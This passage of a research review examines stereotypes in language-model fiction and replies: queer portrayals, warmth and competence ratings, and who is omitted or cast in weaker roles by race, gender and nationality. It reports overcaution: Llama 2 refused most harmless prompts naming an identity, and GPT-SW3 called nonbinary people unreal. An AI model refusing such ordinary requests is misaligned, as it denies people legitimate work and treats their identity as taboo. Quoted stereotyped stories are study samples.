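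The models then acted as schedulers and chose which of two patients, one cisgender and one transgender, would get an appointment. The OpenAI and Gemini models gave significantly more HIV, sexual health and mental health appointments to the transgender patients. Most models favoured cisgender patients for gynaecology and breast care, although many trans men need both. Some of the models' explanations for the mental health choices assumed that a patient was vulnerable just for being transgender.

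The models had to choose one of the patients, so a slight preference could produce a lopsided result. Giving both patients equally urgent symptoms reduced the bias but did not remove it. This suggests that the models relied on the stereotype partly because they lacked other information, as with the default images of women of colour described earlier.

Callihoo, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *How Does LGBTQIA+ Identity Affect LLM Behavior?*, coded 450 ChatGPT replies about mental health and found that disclosing an LGBTQIA+ identity had no substantial effect on how complete or supportive the replies were. This is compatible with the other findings, since a complete and supportive reply can still dwell on the user's sexuality when the user asked for help with insomnia.

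### Warmth, competence and hardship

Ghosal and colleagues measured how often identity comes up, while Ostrow and Lopez (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, examined what kind of person the models describe. They used the Stereotype Content Model, a theory that the psychologist Susan Fiske and others published in 2002. It reduces many stereotypes to two dimensions, *warmth* (whether people see a group as friendly and well-meaning) and *competence* (whether they see it as capable). Groups that score low on both tend to attract contempt and are more often targets of harassment and neglect.

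In the summer of 2024, Ostrow and Lopez put similar questions about women, men, gay men, lesbians, and bisexual, nonbinary and heterosexual people to 97 people and to GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 2. Participants rated how well words such as "sincere" and "capable" described each group on a scale from 1 to 5, chose the best word from a list, and suggested words of their own. The table shows three of the five most common suggestions for each group.

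| Group | People | GPT-3.5 | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonbinary people | confused, weird, brave | inclusive, diverse, courageous | fluid, brave, open-minded |
| Bisexual people | confused, insecure, promiscuous | fluid, diverse, misunderstood | open-minded, fluid, confused |
| Heterosexual people | normal, strong, natural | traditional, trustworthy, honest | traditional, normal, stable |

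Human raters and two of the models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, ranked the groups similarly. They rated nonbinary people lowest overall, women highest on warmth and men highest on competence. The models' ratings were higher overall, mostly between 3 and 4, while the human averages ranged from 2 to 4. Gemini instead tended to rate a group as either warm or competent, but not both.

The survey questions were about how society sees each group, so an answer that describes a real prejudice is correct and is not evidence that the model holds or spreads the stereotype. Ostrow and Lopez acknowledge that the survey is artificial, so they also asked the models for descriptions and stories. They used five prompts and collected 50 texts per group.

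The warmth and competence scores of these texts matched the human survey less closely, though the order on competence was similar. The texts differed most clearly in their plots. A man learns to rock climb and becomes "stronger and more confident", while "whispers and sideways glances" follow a nonbinary character and villagers condemn a bisexual one as a threat to their morals. All three models often used words about struggle, such as "challenges" and "justice", when writing about nonbinary people, bisexuals and lesbians.

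The lists of distinctive words are less reliable. Ostrow and Lopez ranked words by an odds ratio, which favours rare words. One of GPT-3.5's most distinctive words for men is "dragon", presumably because it appeared in a story or two. The study shows that the models reproduce stereotypes in creative writing, but it can't support the paper's claim that they amplify them, because it has no fiction by human writers for comparison.

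The shift towards hardship and good causes also appeared in an earlier model. In *Queer People are People First* (2023), a model presented a successful figure as a business leader when the prompt described her as a straight woman, but focused on philanthropy and inclusivity when the prompt described her as a lesbian.

### From struggle to self-acceptance

Devinney, Björklund and Björklund (2024), in *We Don't Talk About That*, generated stories and other short texts in English with Llama 2 and in Swedish with GPT-SW3, both models from 2023. They closely read the 25 English texts that an automatic topic analysis linked most strongly to nonbinary people. Only a fifth had a named main character described as nonbinary or trans, but self-acceptance was a strong theme. The struggles always ended well, and trans characters often served as "inspirational" reminders to be true to oneself.

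In the English texts linked to women, trans women worried about rejection or harassment, while other women worried about things like work presentations. GPT-SW3 often described women as frightened, and it described trans women in much the same way. The samples are small, and the English topics changed when the researchers repeated the analysis, so these are observations about two old models, not general rates.

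*Emotions and Appraisals in Human and AI-Generated Song Lyrics about Queer Lives* (Klinger and Weber, November 2026), a much larger study, found a similar plot in songs. It compared 5,366 AI-generated songs about queer people with 597 about straight, cis or unspecified people, all from the music services Suno and Mureka. It also used 490 human-written songs associated with queer communities and a large collection of other human-written songs. A program estimated the emotions in each stanza and whether the people in it were in control of events.

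The share of stanzas containing joy was about 10 percentage points higher in human-written queer songs than in other human-written songs of the same genre and decade. The AI songs were much more joyful than the human ones whatever the topic, and naming a queer identity did not significantly change this. The AI's queer songs stood out for moving from sadness and confinement to joy and self-determination, while the human songs had no common emotional arc.

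The human and AI songs are not fully comparable. Many of the human songs are "gay anthems", which queer audiences adopted although they were not written about queer people, while the AI prompts asked for a song "about" a lesbian woman or a trans man. By Ghosal and colleagues' condition, it is therefore hardly a fault that the models wrote about identity, as they did in 86 of 100 songs in an earlier annotation. But the prompts did not ask for a journey from misery to pride. The program was also not trained on lyrics, so its average scores are more reliable than its score for any one stanza.

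### Models that avoid the subject

Devinney and colleagues also found that Llama 2 refused 55.4% of prompts that specified an identity, even when the request was as harmless as a story about going shopping, but only 3.9% of prompts about "someone" or "a person". GPT-SW3 refused less often, but one of its replies was that it could not write about nonbinary people "since they are not real". Devinney and colleagues argue that refusing harmless requests treats identity as taboo and the person who asked as inappropriate.

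Llama 2 refused prompts about some dominant groups more often than prompts about minorities. It refused 9.8% of prompts about "a man" but 92.2% of those about "a white Christian", and it refused prompts about cis people more often than prompts about trans people. Among prompts that combined gender with race, it refused those about white characters more often than those about Black characters, and those about nonbinary characters least often. Explicit mentions of identity seem to have triggered the refusals, and such mentions are less common for dominant groups.

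Models can also avoid queer people by leaving them out. Queer couples rarely appear unless a prompt asks for them. Singular "they" is rare too. According to *Neutrality Bites* (2026), only two of 23,800 generated animal stories used it for an individual animal.

Queer people of colour have received little attention in this research. Devinney and colleagues' refusal rates show whether Llama 2 would write about a Black nonbinary person, but not how it portrayed one. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) examines combinations of gender, sexual orientation and social class in 12 models, including the GPT-5 series. Most of the models portrayed bisexual women as largely middle class, and lesbians and heterosexual women more often as upper class. Such patterns persisted in newer models. *Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models* (2026) points out that the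 few tests for anti-queer bias are mostly in English and often treat gender as binary.

### Too much identity or too little

A developer who responds to Ghosal and colleagues by training a model to say less about identity could produce the refusals that Devinney and colleagues criticise. The two complaints conflict only if every reply should say the same amount about identity. A model could satisfy both by following the user's request. It should write a coming-out story when asked for one, without refusing or lecturing, and keep to the deadlines when asked about an employee who has missed them.

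Open questions about family or holidays are harder. Straight characters often mention their wives and husbands, so it would be wrong for queer characters to say nothing about their identity. A gay man who describes his Christmas without mentioning his partner is hardly better than one who talks only about being gay. A better aim is for queer characters to mention their partners about as often, and as casually, as straight characters do.

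Ghosal and colleagues describe a method that could help to check whether a model treats queer and non-queer prompts alike. Human readers guess which kind of prompt each reply came from. The method assumes that readers are right half the time when a reply contains no clues, and uses the pattern of agreement to estimate the share of replies without clues for each group. If the model treated the groups alike, the two shares would be similar, though neither would need to be 100%. However, real readers may not guess at random, since many people assume that a character is straight until they learn otherwise.

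Equal treatment also can't mean leaving hardship out of stories about queer people. Klinger and Weber cite a survey of more than 100,000 LGBTIQ people in Europe, in which 55% had experienced hate-motivated harassment in the previous year. Ghosal and colleagues accept that it may be realistic for models to write more about discrimination when characters are queer, but point out that queer people have ordinary conversations too. A collection of stories could include both, and some could show hardship without drawing a lesson from it.

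## Who is left out of stories, and who gets the weaker role

When a teacher asks for a story about a student who is good at science, the model usually has to choose the student's name, race and gender. Researchers can collect many answers to open-ended prompts like this and count how often each group appears, if at all, and whether its members tend to give help or need it.

### Early tests on generated fiction

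In *Gender and Representation Bias in GPT-3 Generated Stories*, Lucy and Bamman (2021) gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, sentences about 2,154 main characters from 402 contemporary fiction books. They used only sentences without "he" or "she". GPT-3 continued each sentence five times, and the researchers compared these stories with the passages that followed in the books.

GPT-3's stories about women leaned towards family, feelings and looks, and those about men towards politics, war and machines. The opening sentences could have caused this, since a sentence about a battlefield probably makes a male character more likely. Lucy and Bamman therefore also compared 7,334 paired stories in which GPT-3 continued the same sentence once about a woman and once about a man. The gaps shrank but did not disappear. The gap for family, which was more common in women's stories, fell from 1.4 percentage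 points overall to 0.7 in the paired stories, and the gap for politics, which was more common in men's, fell from 0.8 points to 0.3. These gaps are larger than they look, because the analysis divided the text into 50 topics and the average topic took up only 2%.

The books showed much the same differences, so GPT-3 was largely repeating patterns found in novels written by people. Even when the opening sentence had a female character do something powerful, the words GPT-3 then used to describe her still suggested less power than the words it used for men in general.

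The stories that Cheng and colleagues generated for Marked Personas also covered race. But every prompt named the group, so the stories can't show which groups a model would leave out or put in a supporting role.

### Half a million short stories

Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024) studied who is left out of stories and who gets the weaker role in *Laissez-Faire Harms*, using 500,000 stories of up to 100 words. They collected the stories between August and November 2023 from ChatGPT 3.5, ChatGPT 4, Anthropic's Claude 2.0, Meta's Llama 2 and Google's PaLM 2. They later revised the paper under the title *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases in Narratives*, keeping the same data and formulas.

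The prompts cover 50 everyday situations in the United States. Fifteen are about learning, each in a different school subject, and 15 are about labour, each with a different occupation. The other 20 are about love, which includes love between friends and siblings as well as romantic partners. Every situation has a power-neutral form and a power-laden form, in which one character has more power.

| Domain | Power-neutral form | Power-laden form |
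|---|---|---|
| Learning | A student excels in science class | A star student mentors a struggling student |
| Labour | A doctor works an overtime shift | A doctor provides critical care for a patient |
| Love | Two partners go on a date | One partner pays the bill on a date |

This makes 100 prompts, and each of the five models answered each one 1,000 times. The researchers used the power-neutral stories to measure *omission*, where a group appears less often than its share of the population. They used the power-laden stories to measure *subordination*, where a group appears more often in the weaker role than in the stronger one.

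### Inferring race from a first name

The stories rarely state a character's race, and about 91% of them give characters a first name only. Sorting each name into a single race would be crude, because people of any race may be called Joy. Shieh and colleagues instead used fractional counting, which divides each character among the races in proportion to the real people who have that name:

likelihood of a race, given a name = people with that name who identify as that race / all people with that name

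Most of the likelihoods come from Florida's voter registration records, which contain the first names and self-reported race of about 27 million people. In the researchers' data, a person named Maria has a 72.3% likelihood of being Latine, so every Maria in a story counts as 0.723 of a Latine character, and the other races share the remaining 0.277. Each race's share of all characters is its average likelihood across the characters' names.

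Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of people called Ana are Latine and 20% are white, while 5% of people called Paul are Latine and 85% are white. In a set of stories about one Ana and three Pauls, the Latine share is (0.70 + 3 × 0.05) / 4, or about 21%. The white share is (0.20 + 3 × 0.85) / 4, or about 69%.

The Florida records have no separate categories for Middle Eastern people or Pacific Islanders. For these groups, the researchers used the names of people on Wikipedia, sorted by country. This is a weaker guide to race because people from the same country can be of different races. Florida also has many older residents and a large Cuban community, so its names are not typical of the United States as a whole.

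Gender was easier to infer. The researchers trained a version of GPT-3.5 to pick out names, pronouns, titles and words such as "husband". In 4,600 hand-labelled stories, it found 97% of the gender references and 99% of the names. The method can't identify transgender characters, who may use any pronouns, or bisexual characters, because a story about one couple doesn't show whom else a character might date.

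### Who is missing

To measure omission, Shieh and colleagues divided a group's share of the characters by its share of the US population, which they took from the Census where they could:

representation ratio = share of characters in the group / share of the population in the group

A ratio of 1 means the group appears in proportion to its population, and a ratio of 0.5 means it appears half as often. The table gives medians across the five models.

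| Group | Representation ratio |
|---|---|
| White characters, learning | 1.25 |
| White characters, labour | 1.34 |
| Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander characters, labour | 0.66 |
| Middle Eastern and North African characters, labour | 0.22 |
| Nonbinary characters | 0.10 |
| Couples of two women | 0.28 |
| Couples of two nonbinary people | 0.04 |

For racial minorities, the table shows the highest and lowest figures the researchers found for any minority in any domain, so every racial minority was under-represented. White characters made up 71% to 84% of the total, depending on the model and domain. Women were slightly over-represented relative to their share of the population. Couples other than a man and a woman appeared in fewer than 3% of the romantic stories.

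The choice of data affects some of these figures. White people make up 63.9% of the Florida records but 59.3% of the US population, so names drawn at random from the records would give white characters a ratio of about 1.08. Correcting for this would lower the white ratios to roughly 1.16 and 1.24. But for the classroom stories, comparing with the Census probably understates the gap, because American schoolchildren are less white than the population as a whole.

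The researchers also report that the models hardly ever used names with an Indigenous likelihood above 10%. This is weaker evidence of omission than it seems, because few names in the Florida records could reach even 10%. Indigenous people are a small minority in the state and often share first names with other groups.

A larger problem is that the "neutral" classroom prompts specify a student who excels. A model that rarely portrays Latina girls as excellent students will seem to leave them out altogether, even if it often includes them in other roles. Something close to this happened with the name Maria, which appears 550 times in the neutral classroom stories but 13,580 times as the struggling student in the power-laden ones. For Latine characters, at least, the omission depends heavily on the kind of role.

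The findings on gender and sexuality are more reliable because they don't depend on guessing race from names. They are also consistent with Devinney and colleagues' finding that models often treated dominant identities as the default.

### Who needs help

The subordination ratio compares a group's share of the weaker roles with its share of the stronger ones:

subordination ratio = share of weaker roles held by the group / share of stronger roles held by the group

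A ratio above 1 means that the group appears disproportionately in the weaker role. The ratio can also be calculated for a single name. Five models each wrote 1,000 power-laden classroom stories for each of 15 school subjects, or 75,000 in total, and the prompts specified one star student and one struggling student per story. Maria is the struggling student in 13,580 stories (about 18.1%) and the star in 364 (about 0.49%). Dividing the first percentage by the second gives a ratio of about 37.

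Juan is the struggling student 2,213 times and the star 12 times, a ratio of about 184. Sarah is the struggling student 5,939 times and the star 10,925 times, a ratio of about 0.54, so she is the star nearly twice as often as the struggling student. The table gives these counts and those for some of the other names, with the stronger role first.

| Name | Learning (stronger / weaker) | Labour (stronger / weaker) | Love (stronger / weaker) |
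|---|---|---|---|
| Maria | 364 / 13,580 | 333 / 4,087 | 1,561 / 2,439 |
| Juan | 12 / 2,213 | 0 / 186 | 115 / 965 |
| Jamal | 40 / 211 | 1 / 154 | 10 / 36 |
| Ahmed | 0 / 134 | 0 / 46 | 0 / 36 |
| Priya | 52 / 21 | 0 / 490 | 0 / 10 |
| Amari | 1,251 / 2 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Sarah | 10,925 / 5,939 | 6,822 / 5,193 | 12,072 / 7,563 |
| John | 5,239 / 3,005 | 9,659 / 2,872 | 17,565 / 4,013 |

White names are common in both roles. Struggling students are called Sarah more often than any other name in the table except Maria. But characters called Sarah and John also get most of the stronger roles, while those called Juan, Jamal and Ahmed hardly ever get them. The main exceptions are characters called Amari, a name that is 86.4% Black, and Priya, who are mostly star students. All of those star students come from PaLM 2, and characters with either name don't do well in the other two domains.

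Maria's ratio varies widely between domains, even though the five models are the same. It is about 37 in the classroom and 12 at work, but only 1.6 in stories about love.

Race and gender also interact. When Shieh and colleagues counted all names fractionally, the median ratio of weaker to stronger roles in the classroom was 7.70 for Asian men and 0.45 for Asian women. The order reversed at work, where the ratio was 3.75 for Asian women and 0.86 for Asian men (not significantly different from 1). Women in general tended to be the star students, even in maths, but had the weaker role at work.

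The numbers for nonbinary characters are small. Alex is one of the few names that recur, and in all 32 stories about money with a nonbinary Alex, Alex is the dependent partner. In comparable stories about a man and a woman, the man has the stronger role 66% of the time. Across all the love stories, nonbinary Alex has the stronger role 24 times and the weaker role 46 times. Without the 32 stories about money, Alex has the stronger role 24 times and the weaker role 14 times, so Alex seems to depend on other people for money in particular.

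### Ratios in the hundreds and thousands

A representation ratio of 0.22 means that a group appears about four and a half times less often than expected from its share of the population. The lowest ratio in the table, 0.04, means 25 times less often. The revised paper's summary therefore overstates the omission when it describes the models as "hundreds to thousands of times more likely" to omit or subordinate minority characters.

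The very large numbers come from another measure, the *median racialised subordination ratio*. The researchers first calculate the subordination ratio for only those characters of one gender whose names have more than a 1% likelihood of belonging to a given race. They repeat this with cut-offs of 2%, 3% and so on up to 100%, then take the median. The highest figure they report is 1,308.6, for Latino students in Claude 2.0's stories.

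Fractional counting gives the Asian group a small share of every character named Sarah or John, and there are so many of these characters that they pull the Asian ratio towards the white one. The ratio of 3.75 for Asian women at work therefore probably understates the ratio for characters with recognisably Asian names. Removing the common names avoids this problem, but it can leave very few stories in which the group has the stronger role, which makes the ratio unstable.

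Shieh and colleagues report in a 2025 summary of the study that Claude cast Juan as a struggling student 1,380 times and as a star student once. One more story with Juan as the star would have lowered the ratio of struggling to star roles from 1,380 to 690. Applying the paper's method for estimating uncertainty to these counts gives a 95% interval of roughly 190 to 9,800 for that ratio. For Maria, whose counts are much larger, the same calculation gives about 34 to 41. Even the low end of Juan's interval is extremely lopsided, but one star story is not enough to tell whether the true ratio is in the hundreds or the thousands.

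When a name never has the stronger role, calculating the ratio would mean dividing by zero. For individual names, the researchers avoided this with Laplace smoothing, which usually adds one to each count. Ahmed's 134 to 0 in the classroom becomes 135 to 1. Twice as many stories with the same pattern would give 269 to 1, although the models' portrayal of Ahmed would be no worse.

Even the narrow interval for Maria probably understates the uncertainty, because the method assumes that the stories are independent. A thousand answers to one prompt tend to resemble each other, and models reuse names heavily, as Gemini did with Arthur in the stories about older people. Some of the 13,580 Marias may mostly reflect a few models' tendency to reuse that name for a struggling student, although it would still matter that the name they reused was Latina.

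Counting the ratios that show subordination is more dependable than comparing their sizes, because a few extra stories about Juan would not change the contrast between groups much. The researchers calculated one ratio for each combination of model, domain, gender and race. Among Asian, Black, Latine and Middle Eastern characters, 104 of the 120 ratios showed subordination, compared with one of the 30 among white characters.

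Shieh and colleagues also conclude that the models amplify existing biases. They can measure omission against the Census, but they have no comparable standard for roles. They collected no stories by people, so they can't tell whether a person given the same prompt would be any less likely to call the struggling student Maria. Lucy and Bamman's comparison with novels suggests that we shouldn't assume so, at least for gender.

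### The word "American"

Every prompt contains the word "American", which Shieh and colleagues chose as the everyday term for people who live in the United States. In the power-laden examples they publish, the word always describes the stronger character, and the weaker character has no stated nationality. For example, an "American star student" mentors "a struggling student", and an "American doctor" treats "a patient".

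This matters because earlier research cited by Cheng and colleagues found that models trained on web text associate being American with being white. The wording might lead a model to treat only one of the two characters as American and make the other a foreigner for contrast. The subordination ratio would then partly measure which names the model treats as foreign. Ahmed comes from Cairo in one story, Priya from India in another, and Maria from Mexico in a third.

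The word "American" in the prompts is unlikely to explain everything. Jamal has the weaker role at work in 154 stories and the stronger role in one, and nothing in the example the researchers print suggests that he is foreign. If the wording does explain Maria's ratio, the models are still treating Latina students as less American than white ones, which is a form of othering. That would be a different problem from portraying them as bad at school and would need a different remedy. Researchers could test which problem it is by rerunning the prompts without "American" or with the word applied to both characters. Nguyen and colleagues have since analysed the same stories by nationality.

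### Three stock plots

Shieh and colleagues also read a sample of the stories closely, agreed on definitions of the stereotypes they found, and grouped the stories that shared them. They chose their examples from the largest group for each identity, so the examples should be typical of a common plot. In most cases, though, they don't report what proportion of the stories have that plot.

The most common plot for Middle Eastern, Asian and Latine characters portrays them as perpetual foreigners. In a story by Claude 2.0, Maria has just moved from Mexico and is failing Spanish, her native language, until John teaches it to her. In a ChatGPT 4 story, Ahmed struggles with English as well as engineering and is described as "cantankerous". In a PaLM 2 story, Priya needs help adjusting to American work culture and is grateful to John for providing it.

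Some of the paper's interpretation goes further than the stories support. The 2024 version says that Maria's descriptions include words associated with low intelligence, such as "slow". The closest match in the printed story is a sentence saying that she "slowly" gains confidence, and the paper's revised version drops the example. The objection that the story has a Spanish speaker needing John's help with Spanish is much stronger.

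In the white saviour plot, a white character rescues a minority character, and the story is mainly about how good the rescuer is. In one story by Claude 2.0, Jamal is a father of three who has lost his job. Sara, a social worker, arranges food deliveries, free meals for the children and a payment plan with the power company. Jamal, who does nothing for himself, thanks her, and she replies, "Helping people is my calling". Openly gay and transgender characters often appear in the same position, as clients whose families have thrown them out, and the story doesn't mention the social worker's sexuality.

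The prompts partly explain this plot. They specify a social worker who helps a client in need, so the story has to include a rescue, and 100 words leave little room for the client's own efforts or the causes of poverty. The models determine who gets each role, but the characters' race isn't always clear. The researchers include Ahmed's mentor, Charlie, among the white saviours, although their own method gives his name only about a 31% likelihood of being white.

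The noble savage is a supposedly uncivilised figure admired for being close to nature or ancient wisdom. In a story by ChatGPT 4, a doctor called James treats an Inuit elder by lantern light in a remote Alaskan village. The elder has no name, never speaks, and thanks James with a smile. In another story, a Native American called Dale teaches his friend Jon, a New Yorker, to make dreamcatchers and tells him stories about his ancestors. Dale has the stronger role, so this portrayal would count as favourable under the subordination ratio.

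Indigenous people rarely appear in the paper's 500,000 stories, and when they do, they are seldom shown living modern lives. Of the 109 stories that contain the term "Native American", 68 use it only for a historical topic that students are learning about. When a Native American character has the stronger role, 18 of 19 stories are about teaching a traditional hobby. Twelve of the 13 stories that mention Inuit people are about a sick patient.

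### Signs from newer models

All 500,000 stories date from 2023, and the developers have since replaced the models that wrote them. Studies of newer models have tested parts of the pattern with other designs, so their figures can't be compared directly with those of Shieh and colleagues. *StereoTales*, which tested 23 models in ten languages, also used open-ended stories. Giskard, the AI-testing company that published its results, reports that every model produced harmful stereotypes. That finding covers the traits that models attach to groups but doesn't show who gets the weaker role.

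The evidence on roles is thinner. McKenna and Tshuma (2026), in *He's tinkering in his shed while she cries in the kitchen*, gave 112 story prompts to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot. Men in the stories tended to have plans and ambitions, while women had emotions, relationships and people to look after. This was an informal test in a newspaper opinion piece, but the division is similar to the one Lucy and Bamman found in GPT-3 five years earlier.

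In a study described by the University of Washington (2026), researchers prompted six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, thousands of times to continue a sentence about a talking animal. The models largely avoided gendered pronouns and almost never made the animal female. Melanie Walsh, the study's senior author, suspects that developers use neutral wording to avoid gender bias when a character's gender is unclear. If she is right, an attempt to avoid gender bias has led models to leave out female characters.

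Models sometimes over-represent a minority group. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* compared 36,000 invented patient cases with US statistics on 18 medical conditions. OpenAI's o3-mini over-represented Black patients by a median of 44%, and DeepSeek-R1 by 31%. Both models under-represented Hispanic and white patients. This result is compatible with that of Shieh and colleagues, who count the patient as one of the weaker roles. But the comparison with US statistics covered only patients, not doctors, so it can't show whether Black characters get the weaker role more often than the stronger one.

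Sorting characters into stronger and weaker roles also misses some important differences. *Who is feared and who is protected?*, an audit of how one model writes about migrants, distinguishes between migrants who frighten others, migrants who are afraid, and migrants whom the text defends against a threatening image. A frightening character may have plenty of power in a story, which would count in the group's favour in a subordination ratio.

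Shieh and colleagues have published their stories and code, so other researchers could run the same 100 prompts on current models. To answer the two main objections to the original study, they could also run a version of the prompts without the word "American" and ask some people to write stories from the same prompts.

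## Stories about people from other countries and cultures

Shieh and colleagues sorted characters by race, which puts a Latino student born in Texas in the same group as one who has just arrived from Mexico. Nguyen and colleagues sorted the characters in the same 500,000 stories by nationality instead, partly because the US government had tested AI-generated refugees for training immigration officers. They then had a newer model write about people from 195 countries.

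### Foreigners in American stories

A search for the names of countries and nationalities found 26,774 stories, or 5.4% of the total, that mention somewhere other than the United States. Word matching doesn't show whether "Mexican" describes a patient or a meal, and it counts the name Michael Jordan as a mention of the country Jordan. A version of GPT-4.1 Mini was therefore trained to identify whom each word describes. On 611 hand-labelled examples, 98% of the nationalities the model assigned to the weaker character were correct, compared with 59% for word matching.

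The power-neutral stories mostly mention other countries in connection with what Americans eat, study or visit. Of the 11,830 that mention another country, only 210 (1.8%) do so to describe a character. Nguyen and colleagues contrast this 1.8% with the 14.3% of US residents who were born abroad, but it leaves out the stories that mention no other country. The 210 stories are less than 0.1% of all 250,000 power-neutral stories. Neither percentage measures how many characters are immigrants, since a 100-word story can easily include an immigrant doctor without mentioning where she was born.

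Foreign characters are more common when the prompt includes a weaker role for them. In the power-laden stories, 8,919 references to a non-US nationality describe the weaker character and 145 describe the stronger one, a ratio of 61.5 to 1. Mexico, France and India are the most frequent countries in the weaker role. Italy accounts for 42% of the references in the stronger role, and all but two of those stories are about someone of Italian descent teaching a friend or partner to cook Italian food. No African country appears in the stronger role.

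The prompts call only the stronger character American, so a foreign nationality can appear in that role only as ancestry, as with the Italian cooks. Nguyen, Suresh and Shieh's earlier version of the study, *Representational Harms in LLM-Generated Narratives Against Nationalities Located in the Global South*, acknowledges that the data can't show which nationalities a model would put in the stronger role if the prompts didn't specify one. The ratio mainly shows how rarely the models write about, say, a Mexican-American doctor.

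The earlier version also compared each country's share of the weaker roles with its share of the world's population. Sixteen countries had more than twice their expected share, and seven of them were in the Global South, no more than would be expected by chance. Of the 41 countries with less than half their expected share, 85% were in the Global South, which is significantly more than chance would produce. By this measure, poorer countries stand out more for being absent than for being cast in subordinate roles. However, world population is an odd baseline for stories set in the United States, where far more immigrants come from Mexico than from Indonesia.

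### Patients, new employees and friends

The kind of weaker role also differs by country. For each country with more than 15 characters, Nguyen and colleagues calculated how its characters were distributed across 150 possible roles, one for each of the 50 power-neutral prompts and two for each of the 50 power-laden ones. A clustering program then grouped countries with similar distributions, without using the countries' names or the text of the stories.

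The researchers measured the variety of roles in each cluster by its entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of the cluster's characters with a given role. If every character were a patient, the entropy would be 0 bits. Four equally common roles would give 2 bits, and 150 would give the maximum of 7.23. The last column of the table shows 2^H, the number of equally common roles that would give the same entropy.

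| Countries | Most common role | Share in that role | Entropy (bits) | Equivalent number of roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, Pakistan, Russia, Ukraine | New employee mentored by a software developer | 59.3% | 2.75 | 7 |
| Guatemala, Haiti, Honduras, Kenya, Nepal, Nigeria, Peru, Syria | Patient treated by a doctor | 57.5% | 2.90 | 7 |
| Afghanistan, Iraq, Philippines, Vietnam | Patient treated by a nurse | 50.5% | 2.97 | 8 |
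| France, Italy, Japan, Brazil and ten others | Friend who learns a life skill | 19.5% | 4.27 | 19 |
| China, Ecuador, Mexico, Romania, South Korea, Thailand, Venezuela | Struggling student in a foreign-language class | 17.7% | 4.66 | 25 |

In one story from the cluster that includes Guatemala, an American cardiologist called Elizabeth Osborne uses a device she brought from home to save a girl in a "makeshift clinic". The girl has no name and does nothing. In a story from the cluster that includes France, John teaches his friend Marie to play poker. The story emphasises that Marie is French, and she is still the one being taught, but she enjoys the evening as much as he does. About three-quarters of the stories in that cluster are about friends, romantic partners or siblings.

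The program grouped Afghanistan, Iraq, the Philippines and Vietnam together, although it had no information about their histories of US military occupation. In the example Nguyen and colleagues print, an American nurse treats a "native child" with shrapnel in his chest.

Each entropy figure covers a whole cluster, so it can hide stereotypes of individual nationalities. If every Italian in the stories were a cook and every Australian a surfer, the cluster would seem varied although each nationality was a single type. The friend cluster has 14 countries and the patient cluster has eight, which may account for part of the difference. The last cluster is the most varied, and it consists mostly of what the paper calls the Global Majority, the 135 member countries of the UN's Group of 77. This weakens the paper's claim that the remaining countries, the Global Minority, get more varied portrayals.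 Varied portrayals aren't necessarily dignified, though, since more than a quarter of the characters in that last cluster are struggling in an English or foreign-language class.

Nguyen, Suresh and Shieh found that 95.9% of the stories with British characters were in the domain of love and friendship, compared with 52.0% of those with Chinese characters and 7.4% of those with Indian characters. Within that domain, 39% of the British stories were about romantic partners, compared with 17% of the Chinese ones. They link this difference to a stereotype of Asian people, especially men, as undesirable partners.

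### Other countries in the stronger role

Language models tend to tell users what they want to hear, which researchers call sycophancy. A model asked for a story about "an American doctor" might assume that the user is American and flatter Americans at the expense of foreigners. If so, a model asked for a story about a Nigerian doctor should write about foreign patients who need the doctor's help.

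To test this, Nguyen and colleagues rewrote the 50 power-laden prompts so that the stronger character came from each of 195 countries in turn, as in "a star student from Iran who mentors a struggling student in science class". GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote 30 stories for each combination, or 292,500 in all. Only 172 stories gave a character a foreign nationality, and that character was always in the weaker role. Prompts about the United States produced 21 of these stories, the most for any country, followed by the Netherlands with six. The researchers concluded that the bias is centred on the United States and that sycophancy can't explain it.

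This experiment changed the model as well as the countries, and the change of model or wording probably explains some of the overall drop. In the newer model's stories about Americans, 1.4% (21 out of 1,500) had a foreign character in the weaker role, less than half the rate of about 3.6% in the older stories. Nguyen and colleagues argue that the newer model doesn't write about fewer foreigners, because they put the older rate at 1.8%. They got that figure by dividing 8,919 by all 500,000 stories, but only half of those have a stronger and a weaker role.

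A comparison within the newer model is more convincing. The other 194 countries account for 151 of the 172 stories, or about 0.05% of their 291,000 stories. The rate for the United States is roughly 27 times as high, which is hard to attribute to chance even with only 21 stories. If the model favoured whatever country the prompt named, there should be no such gap.

A model could still flatter users in other ways, such as by making a Nigerian doctor admirable for a Nigerian user without adding a foreigner for contrast. The prompts also don't include where the user lives. The gap could instead reflect the large number of immigrants in the United States, and the count leaves out characters whose origin appears only as a city, such as Cairo. One small model and 172 stories aren't enough to rule all this out. A better test would state the user's country separately from the character's and use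 several models.

The stories still differed in how they described people and places. Nguyen and colleagues looked for phrases distinctive of the Global Majority or the Global Minority using TF-IDF, a score that is high for phrases that are frequent in one text but absent from most others. Phrases distinctive of the Global Majority included "bustling market", "mango tree", "eyes sparkling" and "new beginnings". Those distinctive of the Global Minority included "final exam", "semester end", "coffee breaks" and "star student". "Star student" comes from the prompts, which differed only in the country, so the model seems to have repeated it more often for some countries than for others.

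The researchers say that the Global Majority phrases suggest primitiveness, and some of the stories support this reading. In one, an insurance agent works in Kabul's "bustling marketplace", where insurance is "a foreign concept to many". In another, an Ethiopian man asks his partner to fetch water from the well for the laundry. But mango trees do grow in many of these countries, and a phrase can be distinctive of these stories without being common in them.

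### Marking ordinary life as traditional

An earlier study, *CULTURE-GEN* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), found that models treat some cultures as needing an introduction. The study gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B sentences to complete, such as "My neighbor is Algerian. For dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat". The prompts covered 110 countries and regions and eight topics, including food, music and clothing, with 100 completions for each combination.

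They counted two kinds of marker. The first was the word "traditional" or the name of the culture, as in "traditional Algerian cuisine". The second was an explanation in parentheses, as in "harira (a rich lentil soup)". A completion such as "couscous and Merguez sausages" had neither. Nearly all of GPT-4's completions about the clothing of people from African-Islamic countries and much of Asia contained the first kind, compared with none of its 100 completions about clothing when the prompt named no nationality.

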